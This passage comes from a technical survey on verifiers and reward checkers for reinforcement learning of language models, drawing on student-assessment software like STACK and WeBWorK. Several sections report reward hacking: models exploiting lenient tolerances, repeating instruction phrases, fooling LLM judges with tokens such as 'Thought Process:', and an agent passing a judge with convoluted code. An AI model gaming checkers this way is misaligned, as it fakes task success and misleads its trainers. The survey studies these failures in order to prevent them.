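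*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two language models of different sizes as checkers of programs. Both accepted most correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The model trained with the smaller checker passed 70 per cent of the real tests at its peak, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained with the larger checker. The paper notes that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of accepting wrong programs from that of rejecting correct ones.

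### Test cases, sampling and computer algebra

Benchmarks in physics and symbolic mathematics often need more than string rules, because their answers are formulas with several parameters. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) requires the model to give its formula as a Python function as well. A program runs this function and the correct solution on test cases from different parts of the parameter space and compares the results. This is essentially the method that CALM and WeBWorK use, with the author choosing the points. It doesn't depend on reading LaTeX, but a model that derives the right formula and makes a mistake in the code will fail. The authors acknowledge that the method doesn't suit every problem. They also tried using language models to judge equivalence and found this very prone to error, though the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

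Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, use both main methods from assessment software. They simplify the difference between the answer and the key in SymPy, and they also substitute random values. Their benchmark contains 35,368 problems, many of which add letters to a simpler question. In one example, the answer to an integral is

(A/(BF)) · ln((e²B + 2G) / (2(eB + G))).

The question tells the model that all four letters are positive, an assumption that a STACK author would have to declare.

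*ABench-Physics* (2025) accepts any numerical answer within 1 per cent of the key, a tolerance 100 times wider than WeBWorK's stricter default. To compensate, part of the benchmark uses several versions of each question with different numbers and gives credit only if the model gets all of them right.

Test cases can provide training rewards too. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its solution as a set of small functions. The reward comes partly from unit tests with known outputs and partly from property tests, which check the functions' behavior more generally. The final answer has the largest single weight, and if it is wrong, the model gets only a quarter of the credit for its working. This resembles partial credit in a response tree, except that the checker runs the working instead of comparing it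 with expected steps.

Several recent projects combine computer algebra with language models. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), SymPy checks each answer first. If it can't establish equivalence, Claude Opus 5 compares the answer with the key and a worked solution. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends answers that SymPy rejects to three language models and takes the majority verdict, because simplification, as in `AlgEquiv`, can miss a true equivalence. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) checks numbers and their units, uses Math-Verify for formulas, and uses a language model when these rules fail, for example when they can't parse an answer.

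A second marker that checks only rejected answers can restore marks, but it can't catch answers that the first checker wrongly accepted, and it can wrongly accept others. *MathArena* (2025) avoids this by running a rule-based parser and a language model side by side. When they disagree, a person reads the answer and corrects the parser if necessary. Errors then go unnoticed only when both make the same mistake. This inspection is practical for a benchmark with a limited number of answers, but not for the hundreds of thousands in a training run.

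Combined and model-based methods have agreed closely with human markers. *UGPhysics* (2025) reports 98 per cent agreement between its combination of rules and a language model and human labels on 100 answers, but that sample is too small to distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that its model-based grader marked short answers to olympiad questions almost identically to human markers. However, these were benchmark answers, not answers from a model being trained to score well with that grader. No study seems to have compared random-point evaluation with symbolic simplification on the same model answers, so it is not known how many of SymPy's false rejections could be avoided by evaluating the expressions at a few random points.

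### Whether this work cites the assessment literature

The main studies of reward checkers do not draw on research into computer-aided assessment. Huang and colleagues cite none of it, and Xu and colleagues cite only machine learning research in their main text. Xin's related-work section covers noisy rewards, benchmark audits and software testing methods, but not the marking of students' answers. Gupta and Joshi complain that research on checker errors is scattered across communities that rarely cite one another, and their list of those communities doesn't include assessment.

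The early arguments nevertheless followed a similar course. *MARIO Eval* (2024) criticised direct string comparison, as Wild had done in 1996.

*UGMathBench* (2025) tests language models on undergraduate problems taken from a university's WeBWorK system. The paper's sample of WeBWorK code prints "+ C" after the answer box, so students don't have to type the constant of integration and the answer test doesn't need to check for it.

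## Which assessment practices carry over to reinforcement learning rewards

A model in training produces far more answers than any student. *CWM* reports a training set of 278,000 mathematics questions with answer keys, so eight attempts at each question would produce about 2.2 million answers in one pass through the set.

Students report some false rejections, which doesn't happen when a model produces the answers. Training also rewards the model for every false acceptance, so a fault in the test that one student in a thousand might trigger can come to affect most of the model's answers.

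### The reward gap

If the checker rejects right answers at a rate a and accepts wrong ones at a rate b, the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers, called J in the previous section, shrinks from 1 to

1 − a − b,

which is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 if a = 0.10 and b = 0.02.

That looks like a loss of 12 per cent, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by

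(1 − a − b) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the checker gives. For very large groups, the formula gives these values:

| Share of answers that are right | Perfect checker | a = 0.10, b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 2.83 |

The errors remove 12 per cent of the signal when the model is right half the time, and 72 per cent when it is right 99 per cent of the time. At that stage a perfect checker gives nearly every answer a 1, so a rare wrong answer stands out. If the checker also gives 0 to a tenth of the right answers, the wrong one is hard to tell from them. In Rad and colleagues' model, any false rejections make the share of wrong answers shrink with training time t as 1/t late in training, instead of 1/t². False acceptances alone don't have this effect.

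The model still predicts that training ends at the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, as long as the gap stays positive. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may change during training, and that the formula then gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Experiments with random errors mostly support the theory. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems and reversed all the marks in some groups of attempts. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 it reached with correct marks. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in score runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a larger loss is possible.

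Reversing every mark in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it has the correct sign when p is below one half. The researchers also drew new errors each time a question was repeated, so mistakes on one pass could cancel those on another.

A wrong answer key causes the same marking error on every pass. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that models trained on wrong keys did 8 to 10 per cent worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on correct ones. Earlier work reported almost no loss, but some of the keys it treated as wrong were correct. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong. They also report that a Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of its rewards, even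 though the gap was still 0.4. The formula is therefore not a safe guide for every model.

### Why the false-acceptance rate rises

If the checker accepts 10 of 500 wrong answers because they share some feature, b is 0.02. Training discourages the other 490, which earn nothing. Once 400 of those have gone, the checker accepts 10 of the remaining 100 wrong answers, so b rises to 0.10 although the number of false acceptances hasn't changed. If all 490 go, b is 1 and the gap is 1 − 0.10 − 1 = −0.10, because an answer with the accepted feature always earns 1 while a right answer earns 0.90 on average.

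Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program knows the exact answer, and put deliberate errors into the checker. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly after training:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
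| Rejects right answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the key | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less harm than using a tolerance. With the tolerance, b rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500. By then almost every attempt earned a reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

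Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the checker allowed errors on only one side of the key. This lowered b at the start of training but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low. A checker's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts the results of training with it.

Narrower tolerances did not improve a model that already followed instructions well. Its performance stayed flat throughout training at 0.0001, WeBWorK's stricter default, and got worse at every wider setting tested. A tolerance of 0.0001 is harmless for most students, who rarely make errors as small as 0.01 per cent, but it gives a model that is already nearly right no extra reward for correcting the last digits.

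False rejections, by contrast, tend to become less common during training. When the checker rejected right answers that contained a common piece of LaTeX, Qwen learned to leave it out and reached 85.2 per cent, almost the same as with a correct checker. So if a model can avoid what the checker wrongly rejects and produce what it wrongly accepts, the false rejection rate a falls and the false acceptance rate b rises.

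Training a model against tests that accept some wrong answers doesn't always increase the share of false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports no such increase in models trained on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The gaps in such tests probably differ from one problem to the next, so a model can't learn one trick that works on all of them. A mathematics checker is more vulnerable to such a trick because it applies the same code to every question.

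Most documented exploits in mathematics involve either planted errors or language models as checkers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge rewarded the phrase "Thought Process:" even though it had the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on competition problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The purely rule-based checker's rewards did not diverge from GPT-4o's marks in the training run where Huang and colleagues compared the two. This result favours answer tests over language models as checkers, but it comes from one policy model and one main training set.

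### Seven practices

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random points | With changes | Inference from assessment, with related experiments |
| Symbolic and numerical tests combined | With changes | Tried in training |
| Separate scores for value and form | As a record, but not as part marks | Tried for page layout; inference for algebraic form |
| Rejecting a restated question | Yes | Inference from assessment, with a related case |
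| A "fail" result that removes the sample | With changes | Tried for answers cut off by a length limit |
| Public test tables with known failures | Yes, with regular additions | Tried as an audit |
| Review of rejected answers | With changes | Tried in training |

The cubic that is zero at WebAssign's three fixed test points can be added to any correct answer in x without being detected, so a model that found it could earn rewards for wrong answers on thousands of questions. Testing at fresh random points removes that reward. Some wrong answers would still pass occasionally. On WeBWorK's default range, for example, x passes for |x| one time in 32, so it would earn about 0.03 on average. A model is unlikely to learn to exploit such an unreliable reward. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the word "python" every time ruined training, but the model didn't exploit the word when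 it earned a reward only half the time.

A study of logic puzzles described in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes close to this practice. The checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. A stricter checker that also tested logically equivalent versions of each puzzle prevented this.

Choosing new test points doesn't fix a bad range or tolerance. For example, 1.00005(x² + 1) passes for x² + 1 at any point. For polynomials, the checker can substitute whole numbers and calculate exactly, so it needs no tolerance. It should also use the same points for every attempt in a group, so that identical answers get identical rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* suggests that this consistency matters. When the researchers reversed a tenth of the marks, the best score was 89.1 if they reversed whole groups and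 86.4 if they reversed single answers, though the second figure comes from only two runs.

A checker that combines symbolic and numerical tests and accepts an answer when any one of them succeeds, as Math-Verify does, rejects fewer correct answers but accepts every wrong answer that gets past any single test. In the checker that Xin found accepting 10,001 for 10,000, the numerical test is at fault, because exact subtraction would have left a difference of 1.

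It would be safer to use algebra only to accept answers and sampling only to reject them, and to record the rest as undecided. If the key is an exact number, such as the 2 in Cardano's example, the checker can refuse decimals and calculate both the answer and the key to 50 digits. Agreement to that precision doesn't prove that they are equal, but it would be very hard for a model to find a wrong answer that close to the key.

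Reward checkers often score layout separately from correctness. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1, for the required layout and the right answer, so the model earns a reward only when it gets both. Multiplying scores in the same way would work for an answer's value and its algebraic form. However, a training set of questions and answer keys doesn't specify the required form, so somebody has to add it to each question that needs one.

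Part marks don't carry over to standard GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 0 and one earns 0.1 for having the right value in the wrong form. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so that attempt has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. On a question the model can't yet solve, a small mark for a poor answer therefore counts as much as full marks for a good one. Variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this problem. With standard GRPO, the checker should reward only answers that pass the tests for both value and form, and store the separate scores for researchers to read.

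**Rejecting a restated question.** A student can pass a checker that tests only an answer's value by copying the question, and a model can learn to do the same. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any answer containing "reason step by", a phrase from the instructions, one model began repeating the instructions over and over, and its true success rate fell to 2 per cent.

Checking that the answer differs from the question isn't enough. If the question is to factor x² − 5x + 6, a model could submit x(x − 5) + 6, which differs from the original expression but isn't factorised. A test for the required form rejects both expressions.

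A "fail" result lets the training code remove an attempt when the checker breaks down. Suppose that of eight attempts, two are right, five are wrong, and the checker breaks down on the last. If the breakdown counts as 0, that attempt gets the same advantage as the wrong ones, −0.58, even if it is right. If the training code removes it, the right answers get 1.58, the wrong ones get −0.63, and the removed attempt has no effect on the model.

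Researchers have tried something similar with solutions that reach the length limit. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalizing these solutions adds noise to the rewards, while excluding them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

Removing a sample is unsafe if the model can cause the failure. A wrong answer that crashes the checker would avoid the −0.63 it should get, so on hard questions the model could drift towards expressions like (x + y)^(2^100), which STACK can't expand. Students using STACK have no reason to do this. A reward checker should give 0 to any answer that is unreadable or over a size limit, and remove a sample only for faults that no answer can cause, such as an answer key that doesn't parse.

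**Public test tables with known failures.** Xin's audit resembles STACK's tables of trial pairs. It applied 43 kinds of rewriting to the keys, recorded over 300,000 results, and published the rewritings and verdicts. It recorded "no verdict" separately from "rejected", so a checker that crashed on every wrong answer wouldn't be counted as rejecting them.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, also tests its checker by altering known good solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. In training, an agent still got past an early version of the checker by putting increasingly complicated code into its actions until the language model judging them accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on style stopped this.

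A table of test cases can list only the failures people have found. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that researchers had retrained to resist known tricks. A new search found other tricks that fooled it about 9 to 31 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need to keep adding cases from the answers the model being trained writes, much as STACK's developers add cases that question authors send them.

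The combined checkers of Huang and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues review every answer that the rules reject. A method in Gupta and Joshi's survey needs less computation because it sends only about a tenth of the rejections to a small language model. The results give a running estimate of a, which the training code uses to correct its updates. When the researchers made the checker reject certain formats, the correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

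In training, accepted answers need review even more than rejected ones. If people read 300 accepted answers chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. They have to repeat the review during training because the answers change. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers to 1,000 questions for each saved version of the model.

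Occasional use of a perfect checker can also limit the damage from a faulty one. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, the models that had stalled under the tolerance or "Certainly" faults kept improving. The "python" fault required a perfect checker at every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit but also learned to solve the problem.

### A checker for x² − 5x + 6

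The following illustrative design for "Factor x² − 5x + 6 over the whole numbers" combines these practices. It has not been used in a training run.

1. **Extract the answer.** The solution must contain exactly one box. The checker doesn't look for an answer anywhere else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a checker that took the last number in the text when it found no box. It found an answer in almost every solution, but often picked up a number from the middle of the working.
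2. **Read it.** The checker allows whole numbers, x, brackets, addition, subtraction, multiplication and powers up to 10. It has no function names, so the model can't submit a command such as `factor`. Anything unreadable or longer than 100 characters earns 0.
3. **Check the value.** The checker expands the answer and compares its coefficients with those of the key. It also substitutes three random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, the same three for the whole group, and calculates exactly. If the two methods disagree, the software is almost certainly at fault, so the checker returns "fail" and the training code removes the sample.
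4. **Check the form.** Apart from a possible minus sign in front, the parse tree must be a product of two brackets. Each bracket must contain one term in x and one whole number, and the coefficient of x must be a whole number.
5. **Pay the reward.** An answer earns 1 if both value and form are right, and 0 otherwise. The checker stores the two results separately.

Before training, the researchers run the key and the unfactored question through the checker to confirm that the key earns 1 and the question earns 0. The five answers below are evaluated at x = 17 instead of at random numbers. The key equals 210 there.

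| Answer in the box | Value at x = 17 | Value | Form | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(x-2)(x-3)` | 210 | Right | Right | 1 |
| `(2-x)(3-x)` | 210 | Right | Right | 1 |
| `x^2-5x+6` | 210 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| `(x+2)(x+3)` | 380 | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| `(x-2)(x-3` | None | Unreadable | Unreadable | 0 |

STACK would treat two of these answers differently. The response tree described earlier gives half marks for `(x+2)(x+3)` because the student made a recognisable mistake with signs. The reward here is 0, because in a group with no right answers GRPO would treat the half mark as a full one. STACK would also let a student add the missing bracket in the last answer without penalty. The model cannot correct its answer, and if the sample were removed, unreadable answers would avoid the penalty that wrong ones get.

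If these five answers formed one group, the two correct ones would each have an advantage of 1.22 and the other three would each have −0.82. A checker that tested only value would also give the unfactored question a reward of 1. Its advantage would then be 0.82, the same as for the two correct factorisations, so training would encourage the model to copy the question.

A program could reuse the checker for more than one question by drawing the two roots at random. If it drew 2 twice, the question would be to factor x² − 4x + 4, and the form test would reject the usual answer, (x − 2)², because it is a power rather than a product of two brackets. If the roots were 0 and 3, the test would reject x(x − 3) because the first factor has no whole-number term. The author has to exclude these cases or extend the test, and then add them to the table of trial answers.
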